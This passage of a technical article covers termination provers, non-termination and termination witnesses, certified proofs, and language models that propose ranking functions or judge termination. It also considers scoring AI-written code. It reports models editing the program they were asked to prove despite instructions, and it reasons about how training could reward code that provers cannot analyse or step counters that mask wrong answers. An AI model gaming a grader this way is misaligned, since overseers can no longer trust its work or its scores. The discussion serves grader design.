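This makes it possible to score well without proving termination at all. A tool could search for infinite runs and return "terminates" whenever it found none. If it found 674 of the 800, as PROTON did, this strategy would lose points:

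1,346 × 2 − 126 × 32 = −1,340.

But if it missed no more than 84, the guesses would earn a positive total. Bounty, PROTON's search for repeated states, found 801 of 875 infinite runs in its developers' experiments. At that rate it would miss about 68 of the 800, and the guesses would earn 516 points. These totals ignore the weighting by group. PROTON does run a separate termination check, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish it from a tool that guesses well.

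The penalties lower the scores of less accurate tools. Graves-CPA, an older entry without active support, finished the termination category with −994 points. The weighting can also magnify a single error. A wrong "terminates" verdict subtracts about 505 points from the final total in the group of 34 programs with bit operations, compared with about 10 in the largest group. The weighting doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies rewards and penalties equally.

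### Witnesses for infinite runs

A witness records enough of a prover's argument for a validator, a second tool, to check it. The older format for infinite runs did this poorly. Its rules were vague, and a minimal witness contained little more than the claim that the program loops somewhere. In 2025 Ádám, Ayaziová and colleagues, in *Non-termination Witnesses and Their Validation*, introduced a format with a precise meaning. They illustrate it with a program like this:

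```c
int i = input();
while (i > 0) { if (i != 5) i = i - 1; }
```

If i is 5, the loop never changes it. The witness has a "follow" entry, which requires i to equal 5 just before the loop, and a "cycle" entry, which requires the loop condition to be true infinitely often. The witness is valid if the program has at least one infinite execution that meets both requirements.

The witness format doesn't include a recurrent set. Such a set may need to describe lists in memory or the call stack, which witnesses have no established notation for, and some provers can't easily derive one. The validator itself therefore has to determine why the run can continue.

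CPAchecker, for example, turns the witness and the loop into a formula and uses a solver to find a state that the loop can reach twice. Here the solver finds i = 5 before and after one pass. Witch, another validator, runs the program with symbols in place of inputs and compares saved values with later ones. It can confirm only runs that return to exactly the same state, so it may fail to confirm a correct witness for a run in which a variable keeps growing.

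Ádám and colleagues tested the format on 992 programs that can run forever:

| Source of the witnesses | Witnesses | Confirmed by at least one validator |
|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic | 658 | 100% |
| Ultimate Automizer, on transformed programs | 73 | 100% |
| CPAchecker, on transformed programs | 71 | 100% |
| EmergenTheta | 151 | 95% |
| Thorn | 221 | 90% |
| Theta | 205 | 84% |

Witch confirmed all 658 of Symbiotic's witnesses, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because Witch uses parts of Symbiotic's code. A bug in the shared code could affect both the verdict and its check. No other validator confirmed more than 241 of the witnesses.

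Validators often disagreed about witnesses in the old format. Of the 667 that PROTON produced at SV-COMP 2025, 505 were confirmed by at least one validator. CPAchecker rejected only one, while Ultimate Automizer rejected 467. All the programs PROTON was judging can run forever, so a rejected witness did not mean the verdict was wrong. For the same reason, neither set of results shows how often a validator would confirm a false "runs forever" verdict.

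Checking a witness usually takes much less time than finding the infinite run. The competition gives validators 90 seconds for these witnesses, a tenth of the time it gives provers. In 2026, Witch correctly judged 1,298 of 1,483 witnesses in the newer formats, taking about a second of processor time each. Ultimate Automizer correctly judged 1,426, taking about 33 seconds each. Beyer and Strejček list no wrong judgments for either tool, but the reference answer for most witnesses comes from a vote among validators, so a mistake shared by most validators would be counted as correct.

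If the witness gives specific inputs and the state repeats early, a grader can check the verdict more directly by compiling the program, running it on those inputs and comparing its complete state at successive loop tests. If the state and the remaining inputs repeat, the compiled program can run forever, whatever model the prover used.

### Witnesses for termination

A termination witness is harder to design because it must cover every run and because provers use different arguments, including ranking functions and invariants of transformed programs. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) shows how to express these arguments as transition invariants, the relations between earlier and later states that Terminator used. For each loop, the witness contains a formula that compares the variables' current values with their values at any earlier visit to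 the loop.

Nested loops show why the formula has to cover more than the loop itself:

```c
while (x > 0) {
    y = 0;
    while (y < x) y = y + 1;
    x = x - 1;
}
```

The inner loop has the ranking function x − y, so an obvious formula for it is "x − y is lower than before". This is true within one run of the inner loop but false across several. The inner test can see x = 3 and y = 2, and later x = 2 and y = 0, so x − y rises from 1 to 2. The correct formula is

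x′ − y′ < x − y  or  x′ < x,

where the primes mark the later visit.

The first of the validator's two checks is that the formula holds for every pair of visits to the loop test in the same run. The validator can prove this by induction, using an SMT solver to show that the formula holds after one pass, and that if it holds after some number of passes, it still holds after one more. The validator must also check any ordinary invariants that this step uses.

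Second, the formula must rule out infinite sequences of states, or split into finitely many parts that each do. One method is to use the number of states the formula still allows as a ranking function and show that it falls with every step. For example, if the formula is x′ < x and x is a signed 8-bit integer, there are 133 lower values when x is 5 and 132 when x is 4.

That method works only if the formula's variables have finite ranges. For other formulas, the validator can build a new loop that gives the variables any values the formula allows, then run a termination prover on it. The check still depends on a prover, but the new loop is usually much simpler than the original program.

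Beyer and colleagues tested witnesses from four combinations of tools on programs that terminate. Of the 1,579 witnesses, 1,447 (92%) were confirmed by at least one validator. The rate was 98% for Ultimate Automizer on transformed programs and 96% for ranking functions from CPAchecker, but only 74% for Goblint. Goblint's witnesses contained an average of 12 invariants per program, although most of the programs had no more than two loops. Validators had to check every invariant, and they usually ran out of time or memory on the witnesses they could not confirm.

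The two methods that CPAchecker applies directly to the witness were faster on average than its own search for a proof. A third method, which turns the check into a question about reachable states, saved time only when finding the proof had taken more than ten seconds. Witnesses also let one tool use another's results. With witnesses from Ultimate Automizer, one of CPAchecker's validators confirmed termination for 167 programs that CPAchecker could not prove terminating by itself.

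These validators had 15 minutes per witness, while SV-COMP 2026 allowed five, so the confirmed share might be lower under competition limits. Coverage is a bigger problem, since no combination of tools produced more than 482 witnesses, although the main termination category alone contains 1,346 terminating programs. The tool that transformed programs for three of the four combinations has limited support for arrays and structures.

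At SV-COMP 2026, 11 tools produced termination witnesses and four validators checked them. The competition will officially support these witnesses in 2027. If it then requires a confirmed witness for "terminates", as it already does for "runs forever", an unsupported guess will no longer earn points.

### Certified proofs

A validator can have bugs of its own. To guard against this, the developers of CeTA, a validator built mainly at the University of Innsbruck, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that if CeTA accepts a termination proof, the system terminates. A prover can use any method, however complicated or unreliable, as long as it writes out a proof that CeTA can check.

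Such certificates are most common for rewriting systems, which are sets of replacement rules. For example, the single rule "replace ab with ba" turns abb into bab and then bba, where it no longer applies. The rewriting always stops because each replacement moves an a to the right.

The 2026 Termination Competition showed the value of certificates. Jörg Endrullis contributed 16 new string-rewriting systems that were meant to run forever without a repeating loop. According to Frohn, the tools produced a certified proof that one of them terminates and a certified loop for another, so the intended answers for both were wrong. AProVE also produced a faulty termination proof for one of the systems. In that category, the version of AProVE that produced certified proofs outperformed the ordinary version.

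The competition also exposed a bug in another prover, NTI. Many certificates failed, possibly because the system stopped the prover Matchbox while it was still printing them. A failed certificate doesn't mean the verdict is wrong, so a grader should treat it as "unknown".

### From the transition system back to C

CeTA can also check ranking functions and invariants for integer transition systems, but this check doesn't cover the translation from C. In the earlier list program, AProVE replaced a linked list with its length ℓ and proved that ℓ falls on every pass. A certificate for the resulting transition system would confirm that proof, but it wouldn't show that ℓ was the length of the list or that the translation included every possible run of the program.

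Witnesses refer to lines and variables in the C source, so their validators do check the program itself. But these validators are ordinary software, and each relies on its own model of C:

| Evidence for the verdict | What it applies to | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" from PROTON, without a proof | the cases that the tool examined | all other cases, and the tool |
| Confirmed witness | the C program, as the validator models it | the validator and its model of C |
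| CeTA certificate for a transition system | the transition system | the translation from C, and Isabelle |
| Repeated state in the compiled program | that program on those inputs | the comparison of states |

A validated verdict is less likely to be wrong if the validator shares little code with the prover and both use the real program's arithmetic. If both treat an unsigned counter as a mathematical integer, for example, the validator can confirm a "terminates" verdict for a loop that never ends.

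## Language models as writers of termination proofs and as judges

A language model can propose a ranking function and leave the proof to a sound tool, because a checker can test the function whatever its source. A bad proposal wastes time but can't lead to a wrong verdict of "terminates". A model can also read the program and return a verdict itself, but then there is no proof to check.

### How RAINFALL gets a proof from a model

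In October 2026, Li and colleagues published RAINFALL, a tool that asks a language model to fill four marked slots in a C program. Here is their x, y loop, which needs the multiphase function (−y, x), with shortened variable names and all four slots filled:

```c
int old1, old2, new1 = -y, new2 = x;        /* slot 1 */
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1;  old2 = new2;              /* slot 2 */
    x = x - y;  y = y + 1;
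    new1 = -y;  new2 = x;                   /* slot 3 */
    assert((old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) ||    /* slot 4 */
           (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2));
    assert(new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0));
}
```

The new variables store the values of −y and x before and after each pass. The first assertion requires −y to fall until it is negative, and x to fall from then on. The second requires the loop to have ended if x has become negative. If neither assertion can fail, the loop terminates. Terminator also reduced termination to checking assertions, but it used a constraint solver to find the functions.

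RAINFALL's prompt defines lexicographic and multiphase functions and includes a few solved examples. The tool then puts the model's answer through three checks.

The first check removes the inserted code and compares the rest with the original program. Li and colleagues added it because models sometimes edit the program despite instructions not to. In their example, the model changed `x = x - y` to `x = x - 1` and proposed x as the ranking function. After that change, x falls by 1 on every pass, so the other two checks would accept the proof even though it is about a different program. The first check reported three errors across 170 programs.

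A grader needs this check even more when the code is faulty. Given the loop `while (n != i) i = i + 2`, a model might correct the condition to `n > i` out of habit and then write a valid proof for the corrected loop.

The second check looks for missing assertions, and it reported 16 errors on the same 170 programs. If the model leaves out `old2 > new2`, the assertions no longer require x to decrease. They would also hold for a non-terminating loop that adds y to x whenever y is positive.

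The third check passes the program to Ultimate Automizer, which tries to prove within 60 seconds that the assertions can't fail. In one attempt, the model proposed (−y, x − 2). Ultimate found a counterexample starting from x = 1 and y = 1, where −y and x − 2 are both already −1 but the loop makes another pass. RAINFALL sent the failed assertion and the counterexample back to the model. The model replaced x − 2 with x, and the revised proposal passed all three checks.

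RAINFALL gives the model up to six attempts per program. It proved termination for 302 of its 358 test programs on the first attempt, 321 by the second and 333 by the fifth. On the set of 170, it proved 161 with full feedback and 155 when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model returns only the ranking function and the tool writes the assertions. It proved that 326 programs terminate, only seven fewer than the original design. The variant seems safer for a grader because the model never rewrites the program.

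### What the model adds to existing provers

The test programs came from two public collections of C programs, and each tool had 30 minutes per program. RAINFALL and the earlier tool LOOPY both used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Tool | Solved (of 358) | Average time per solved program |
|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 333 | 57 s |
| LOOPY | 314 | 201 s |
| PROTON | 311 | 139 s |
| Ultimate Automizer | 283 | 8 s |
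| AProVE | 282 | 21 s |

RAINFALL and PROTON together solved 346 programs. The 13 that only PROTON solved may not have proofs, since some of PROTON's "terminates" verdicts come from its unsound check. PROTON's own fine-tuned language model contributed very little. It solved 15 programs by itself, and PROTON could solve all 15 without it.

RAINFALL found some ranking functions that the conventional provers missed. It proposed the three-phase function (z + 1, y, x + 1) for a loop on which AProVE timed out and Ultimate crashed. The function is linear and would fit a standard multiphase template, so the difficulty for the provers was finding it. Another loop needed a lexicographic list of four functions, one of which has a different formula when x is 0.

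The cost depends heavily on the model. These are the results on the set of 170:

| Model | Programs proved (of 170) | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 163 | $0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 161 | $0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 160 | $0.287 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 156 | $0.039 |
| Qwen-Plus 3.6 | 138 | $0.077 |

At these prices, 1,000 programs would cost $15 with DeepSeek and $287 with Claude. A grader could spend less by running Ultimate first. Ultimate proved 116 of the 170 programs by itself, which would leave 54 for the model.

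#### Where it failed

RAINFALL with DeepSeek failed on nine of the 170 programs, and in several cases the proposed function was correct:

- Five programs had loops with remainders or multiplication. With ten minutes for the check in place of one, Ultimate confirmed the proposed functions for three of them.
- On three programs, DeepSeek proposed functions with separate formulas for different ranges of values, and Ultimate couldn't confirm them even in ten minutes. GPT-5.5 proposed functions that passed within one minute.
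- On the last program, the model used up all its attempts, and neither the longer limit nor GPT-5.5 helped.

DynamiTe had the same problem with nonlinear programs. Better proposals have not solved it, so a grader that uses a model this way should allow more time for checking nonlinear loops.

#### Limits of the test

Every test program has a single loop. Li and colleagues say that programs with several loops can be split into single-loop problems, but they leave this for later work. Ordinary generated code often has nested loops, so the success rate on such code could be quite different.

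Their termination argument also leaves out overflow. In the x, y loop, if x starts at 1 and y at −100,000, x climbs to about 5 billion before falling. A 32-bit signed integer can't hold that value, so the mathematical proof doesn't cover this run of the C program.

All 358 programs in the test terminate, so it couldn't reveal whether RAINFALL would wrongly answer "terminates" for a program that runs forever. The three checks protect against that error, but they depend on the code that performs them, including Ultimate and its model of C. RAINFALL also cannot prove that a program runs forever. Given such a program, it would try to repair its proposals until it ran out of attempts or time, then return "unknown", so these faulty programs would be among the slowest to grade.

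The programs are public, and the models may have seen them in training together with their ranking functions. Li and colleagues note that no public collection contains the assertions that RAINFALL prompts for. But the variant that prompts only for the function produced more proofs on the first attempt (312 against 302), and they suggest contamination as a possible reason. The two collections also overlap, so the total of 358 counts some programs twice.

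### Other things a model can propose

*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) presents LOOPY. It prompts the model for invariants as well as a ranking function, because its checker, Frama-C, doesn't search for invariants in this setup. RAINFALL uses Ultimate to search for them.

Models often guess a mix of right and wrong invariants. LOOPY collects the guesses from several answers, removes those that Frama-C can't confirm, and repeats this until Frama-C can confirm all the remaining guesses together. For example, the earlier loop starts with y = 1, subtracts y from x and adds 1 to y. If the model guesses y ≥ 1 and y ≤ x, LOOPY removes y ≤ x because x may start at 0, and keeps y ≥ 1, which the proof needs.

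GPT-4 with a basic prompt proved termination for 49 of 281 single-loop programs. LOOPY raised this to 133 with a prompt that defined a ranking function, to 170 by also asking for lexicographic functions, and to 181 by asking for multiphase ones. The prover Ultimate proved 236. LOOPY and Ultimate together proved 255, 19 more than Ultimate alone, so in 2024 the model was mainly useful for programs that Ultimate couldn't prove.

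Li and colleagues later removed 93 duplicates from the same collection and reran LOOPY with DeepSeek as the model. LOOPY proved termination for 164 of the remaining 188 programs, three fewer than Ultimate. The duplicates make the percentages hard to compare exactly, but much of the improvement probably comes from the newer model.

*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026) presents LIFT, which prompts a language model for an upper limit on the number of passes a loop makes. The limit doesn't have to be tight. For example, a loop that starts at i = 0 and adds 2 to i while n > i makes about n/2 passes, but n and n + 10 are both valid limits for any positive n. If the checker rejects a limit or can't verify it, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model feedback for another attempt. A checked limit proves termination and bounds the number of passes, while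 a lexicographic ranking function may prove termination without giving a bound.

LIFT's developers report that it proved termination for 152 of 171 programs. Li and colleagues reran it with DeepSeek and at most six attempts, and it proved termination for 140 of 170. They also note that someone must add code to each program by hand before LIFT can work on it.

#### Small networks as ranking functions

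Before language models could do this, researchers trained a small neural network for each program and used the network itself as the ranking function. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, give this example:

```c
while (x < y || x < z) x++;
```

No single linear function works, because y − x can be far below zero while x < z keeps the loop going. But this function does:

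max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

The ranking function can't be negative, and it falls by at least 1 on every pass through the loop. It is a neural network with two neurons, since a common type of neuron computes a linear expression and replaces negative results with 0.

The network's coefficients are learned from runs of the program on sample inputs, with the variables recorded at each loop test. With x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10, for example, x climbs from 5 to 10. Training penalises the network wherever its output falls by less than 1 between two consecutive records. On this run, the trained network outputs 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. An SMT solver then checks that the output falls on every possible pass through the loop.

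The method succeeded on more than 75% of a standard set of programs, usually with fewer than ten neurons. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) extends the approach to temporal requirements, such as the requirement that a server must answer each request. It retrains the network if the solver finds a counterexample.

These networks learn from scratch on each program, using only recorded runs. A language model can use the source code, including the loop condition, which often suggests the ranking function.

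### Asking the model for a verdict

Sultan and colleagues tested language models as judges on 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. Each model received the C program with numbered lines and could return "terminates", "runs forever" or "unknown". For "runs forever", it also had to write a witness (a graph of the infinite path), which Ultimate Automizer then checked. The researchers stated in the prompt that wrong answers lose points and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most.

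The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model. They scored single answers and a voting rule. The rule picks ten of the 20 answers and returns a verdict if all the definite ones among them agree, and "unknown" otherwise.

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with voting | "Unknown" with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
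| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The maximum possible score was 4,079. In the competition, PROTON scored 3,685, Ultimate Automizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so GPT-5 with voting would have come second.

Voting helped the weaker models most because it turned many of their wrong answers into "unknown". It removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, but if a model makes the same mistake about a loop in all ten answers, the mistake remains. Voting also uses more tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an average prompt and answer came to about 11,900 tokens, so ten answers need about 119,000 per program.

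These scores measure how often the models were right, but not whether they had a valid reason. As in the competition, a model could get credit for correctly answering "terminates" without giving a proof.

GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.98 on terminating programs. F1 combines the share of the model's "terminates" verdicts that were correct with the share of terminating programs it identified. If both were 98%, one "terminates" verdict in 50 would be wrong. When the leading provers at SV-COMP 2026 gave a definite verdict, it was wrong far less often, but they left many programs unanswered.

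#### When the model has to show the infinite run

Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "runs forever" verdicts came with a witness that Ultimate accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40.7%, and the other three models were between 25% and 31%. GPT-5's witnesses were all well formed, but Ultimate rejected most of them for their content.

The low confirmation rate is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Sultan and colleagues used a single validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it. Ultimate is also strict with witnesses in this older format, and at SV-COMP 2025 it accepted at most 30% of PROTON's. GPT-5's acceptance rate was higher, though on a different selection of programs. The low rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 guessed the other 59% of its verdicts, but a grader would have no confirmed evidence for them.

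The researchers also tried a simpler kind of evidence, a condition on the inputs that describes exactly when the program runs forever. One of their examples contains this loop:

```c
while (y > 0) {
    if (x < 0) y = ~x;
    else y = y - 1;
}
```

The operation `~x` flips every bit of x, which gives −x − 1. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop stops. If x is −2, y becomes 1 on every pass and the loop never ends. Meta's model CWM correctly answered that the loop runs forever when x < −1 and y > 0.

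On 40 short programs with linear conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition in 87% of its answers, while 80% of its answers in the graph format were valid. On 40 programs with products and squares, it gave the exact condition in 77%. In most of the mistakes, the condition ignored a test before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that cause an infinite run.

A partial condition counted as wrong in this experiment, but it can still be enough for a grader, which needs only one allowed input that makes the program run forever. In the example, the grader could run the compiled loop with x = −2 and y = 1 and check that the state repeats.

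### Longer programs and newer models

All five models scored lower on longer programs. The programs GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500. Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the mistakes, since longer programs also tend to have more variables and branches.

GPT-5's error rate also varied with the kind of program. It made almost no mistakes on groups of programs built around loops, arrays or recursion, but it failed on 15% of a group derived from multi-threaded code, mostly by reporting infinite runs in programs that terminate.

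*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, from May 2026, tested 14 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7. Its termination test had 50 programs that terminate and 50 that can run forever. The models had to choose between the two verdicts, with no "unknown" and with extended reasoning switched off. Four of them show how much judges can differ:

| Model | Terminating programs judged correctly | Nonterminating programs judged correctly | Nonterminating, 101–400 lines |
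|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.5% | 91.5% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 47.5% | 5% |

The last column covers only about ten programs, so its exact values mean little, but the drop for Mistral Large 3 is far too big to be due to chance. It output "terminates" for almost every longer program, so it was correct on all the ones that do terminate.

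In about half of the infinite runs it missed, the model confused "can terminate" with "must terminate". For `while (n != i) i = i + 2`, such a judge might see that the loop stops when n is 10 and conclude that the program terminates. Claude Opus 4.7 itself sorted the mistakes into categories, so the proportion is approximate. Prompting the judge for an input that makes the program run forever might prevent some of these mistakes.

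The same study trained the small model Qwen3-8B on records of program bugs. With reasoning switched on, its detection of nonterminating programs rose from 82.5% to 94.5%, but its accuracy on terminating ones fell from 94.5% to 83%. The researchers attribute the overall fall on correct programs to answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. A grader would still have no usable answer for those programs.

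Models have improved quickly since these tests, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. Users would still have to measure its error rate, and do so again whenever the model changes, whereas a proof checker's reliability doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof.

### When the judge resembles the author

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, of which 200 can run forever, and a judge with Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on termination reviews them:

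| | Judged to terminate | Judged to run forever |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 that terminate | 9,653 | 147 |
| 200 that can run forever | 22 | 178 |

The judge catches most of the faulty programs, but 45% of the programs it rejects are correct. So a "runs forever" verdict without evidence would be a poor reason to fail a program, even though the judge is right about 98% of the time on this mix of programs.

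The calculation also assumes that the judge detects the author's bugs as reliably as those in the benchmark. This is doubtful if the two models are similar. For example, a model that makes the same mistake about wrap-around as Mistral Large 3 could write a loop that depends on it, and a judge that makes that mistake too would approve the loop. If shared mistakes lowered the detection rate from 89% to 50%, 100 of the 200 faulty programs would pass, and running the same judge ten times would hardly help.

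Neither study tested judges on code written by language models, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could be small, because many infinite loops are probably slips that the author would notice on a second reading. One could measure the effect by taking generated programs that a prover has shown to run forever and comparing how many the author model and an unrelated model approve. The result would cover only bugs that provers can find.

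A judge from a different model family may miss different errors. GPT-OSS 120B caught every nonterminating program in the 2026 test, including those that Claude Opus 4.7 missed. But it rejected almost a quarter of the correct programs, so a grader that requires both judges to approve a program would reject at least that many.

Comments in the code are another risk. A generated program may have the comment `/* n shrinks on every pass, so this always stops */` above a loop where n doesn't shrink. A prover ignores the comment, but a judge may believe it, so a grader should remove comments first. The May 2026 study removed all comments from its programs because they might have given models the answers, so its results don't show how easily a comment can mislead a judge.

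None of this affects a model that only proposes proofs. The same model can write the program and fill RAINFALL's slots, because a misunderstanding carried from one task to the other makes an assertion fail. Having written the loop may also help the model explain why it stops. A grader can therefore ask a judge to support "terminates" with a ranking function or "runs forever" with a specific input, and then check that evidence. If the check fails or runs out of time, the grader has only the model's opinion. For the Collatz loop over the mathematical integers, a judge might confidently answer "terminates", and no existing tool could confirm or refute it.

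## Turning verdicts into scores for AI-written code

Suppose a model has to write a C function that returns the integer square root of n, for any n from 0 to 1,000,000. A complete grader could work like this:

1. Compile the function with the same arithmetic that the prover assumes. In GCC and Clang, for example, the option `-fwrapv` makes signed integers wrap around.
2. Run ordinary tests under a time limit. A function that returns 0 for every input always terminates, so a termination proof is worth little without them.
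3. Add a harness, a short `main` function that calls the code with every input the task allows.
4. Run one or more provers, and log the cause of each "unknown".
5. Check the evidence. If a prover reports an infinite run, replay it in the compiled program or send the witness to a validator.
6. Combine the results into a score.

The harness could look like this:

```c
int main(void) {
    int n = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
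    if (n < 0 || n > 1000000) return 0;
    return isqrt(n);
}
```

The grader has to supply the harness, because a model that wrote its own could restrict n to 0 and get a termination proof for almost any loop.

Tools for the first five steps already exist. The last step requires a decision about what "unknown" is worth.

### Similar rewards in existing work

No paper on arXiv appears to use a termination prover for ordinary C or Java code to train or evaluate code-writing models. AI companies don't publish all their methods, so one of them may have tried it privately.

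The nearest published example uses languages in which whoever writes the program also supplies the proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. The models wrote programs for Dafny and for the Python verifier Nagini, and the reward depended on which parts of the proof succeeded.

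Termination is one of five parts of the score. When a model writes new code, the required result has a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. If a task involves all five parts, a program that lacks only the termination proof scores 2.25/2.5 = 0.9, while one with a complete proof scores 1 + 2 = 3.

The largest model originally succeeded on 66.1% of held-out code-writing tasks in Dafny. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 71.0%, and training with partial credit raised it to 93.5%. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so if they all fail and score 0, the model learns nothing from them. A grader that gives every "unknown" the same score would often cause this problem.

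*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also describes training a model on feedback from Dafny. For ordinary C, *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) used ESBMC to label 112,000 programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo, but the labels concern security vulnerabilities. *CWM* (2025) tested whether models could predict termination for 230 Python programs, counting a timeout as an infinite run. Its developers suggest exploring logical proofs instead.

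### Three ways to score "unknown"

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes 100 programs, 95 of which always stop. The prover proves termination for 70% of those 95, which is 66.5 programs on average, and returns "unknown" for the rest of the 100.

If "unknown" counts as a fail, 33.5 programs fail, but 28.5 of them are good, so about 85% of the failures are mistakes. If "unknown" counts as a pass, all 100 programs pass, including the five faulty ones. If the grader leaves out the unknowns, it grades only 66.5 programs and all of them pass. The last two rules would give every model 100%, because this prover never reports an infinite run.

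Now add a second tool that confirms infinite runs in three of the five faulty programs:

| Rule for "unknown" | Score with the prover alone | Score with both tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Pass | 100% | 97% |
| Left out | 100% | 95.7% |

The true figure is 95%. Leaving out the unknowns gives a score close to that here because the tools settle similar shares of the good programs (70%) and the faulty ones (60%). If the second tool found only one of the five infinite runs, the score would be 98.5%. Real tools can be much more uneven. At SV-COMP 2026, AProVE settled 72% of the terminating programs but only about 10% of the nonterminating ones.

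Counting "unknown" as a fail can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose only 90 of a second model's 100 programs stop, but their loops are simpler and the prover proves that 80% of those 90 stop. The second model scores 72%, higher than the first model's 66.5%, even though it writes twice as many faulty programs.

An evaluation could report a range. With both tools, between 66.5% and 97% of the first model's programs terminate, provided the verdicts are correct. Inspecting a random sample of the unknowns could narrow that range. Training requires a single number for each program, so someone has to decide how to score the unknowns.

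### What a model would learn from each rule

Nobody appears to have trained a model on these rules, so their effects are a matter of inference.

If "unknown" counts as a fail, the model benefits from writing loops that are easy to prove. This can be harmless. Here are two versions of the square-root loop, both starting from a = 0:

```c
while ((a+1)*(a+1) <= n) a = a + 1;

while (a < n && (a+1)*(a+1) <= n) a = a + 1;
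```

The added test `a < n` never changes the result, because it holds whenever the other condition does. But it lets the prover use n − a as the ranking function without nonlinear reasoning.

Other changes would make the code worse. Ultimate Automizer could not prove termination for any of the 32 programs that use the hash-table library uthash. A model trained against it might stop using such libraries and search a plain array from the start each time. Looking up each of 100,000 entries once would then take about 5 billion comparisons, instead of a few hundred thousand with a hash table. The model might also avoid multiplication in loop conditions, even where it is the natural choice.

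If "unknown" counts as a pass, the model is rewarded for code that the prover can't analyze. The loop `while (n != i) i = i + 2` fails if a tool finds the infinite run. But AProVE doesn't support floating-point numbers, so adding a floating-point calculation to the function could turn that verdict into "unknown" and let the faulty loop pass. The model doesn't have to plan this, because if some of its faulty programs happen to contain such calculations, they score higher and training makes them more common.

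Leaving out unknown verdicts creates a weaker form of the same incentive, since no score is still better than a fail. It also leaves little to learn from, because if every graded attempt at a task gets "terminates", they all have the same score.

A narrow reward can also make a model's code worse overall. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models only for valid syntax. Two models' scores barely changed, but DiffuCoder got worse on every benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, its success rate fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Most of the score should therefore come from tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends basing rewards for generated code on running it whenever possible.

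The safest use of a termination prover in training is probably to deduct points only for a confirmed infinite run and leave everything else to the tests. This still somewhat rewards code that the prover can't analyze, so the operators would need to watch for a rising share of unknown verdicts. They could also occasionally run a prover not used in training on a sample of the code.

### Step counters

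A model can make any loop provably finite by limiting the number of passes. This function counts how many passes the Collatz loop needs to reach 1:

```c
int steps = 0;
while (n > 1 && steps < 100) {
    if (n % 2 == 1) n = 3*n + 1;
    else n = n / 2;
    steps = steps + 1;
}
return steps;
```

An AI-written function might count the Collatz steps from n to 1 but stop at a limit of 100 steps. Proving that it terminates for every positive n would be an open problem without the limit, but the limit makes 100 − steps a ranking function, which proves termination. The function correctly returns 8 for n = 6, but for n = 27 it returns 100 when the right answer is 111. If no test has an answer above 100, the function gets full marks.

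A step counter can also hide a bug. The faulty binary search gets stuck because it keeps setting `lo` to the same value. With a counter, it would stop and return a wrong answer, which is easier for a user to miss than a hang.

The grader could catch this by raising the limit tenfold and rerunning the tests. If any output changes, the limit was affecting the answer. The grader could also add an assertion that the loop never stops because of the counter. A bounded model checker with enough copies of the loop body could then find n = 27 as a counterexample.

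Limiting the number of times a loop can run is sometimes good engineering, especially if the loop depends on something outside the program. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 projects that build agents on language models. The scan reported 74 possible endless loops, and the researchers confirmed 68. In one project, a planner calls a language model repeatedly until the reply has the right format. No proof can guarantee that a valid reply will arrive, and each attempt costs money, so the code should stop after a few tries and report an error.

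Limits also suit numerical methods. The earlier loop for √2 never stops in double precision because its tolerance is too small, but its estimate is as accurate as it will get after a few passes. A limit of 50 passes would make the loop stop without making the result less accurate.

In both cases, the caller either learns that the limit was reached or gets a good enough answer. The Collatz function instead returns 100 as if it were the true count. A grader could therefore accept a limit if the task allows an error or an approximate answer, and include tests that reach the limit.

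### Finite but far too slow

This code divides a by b, both unsigned 64-bit integers, by counting subtractions:

```c
uint64_t q = 0;
while (a >= b) { a = a - b;  q = q + 1; }
```

If b is at least 1, q is always correct and the loop always stops, so a termination prover would correctly pass this code. But with a = 10^19 and b = 1, the loop makes 10^19 passes, which takes 317 years at a billion passes per second.

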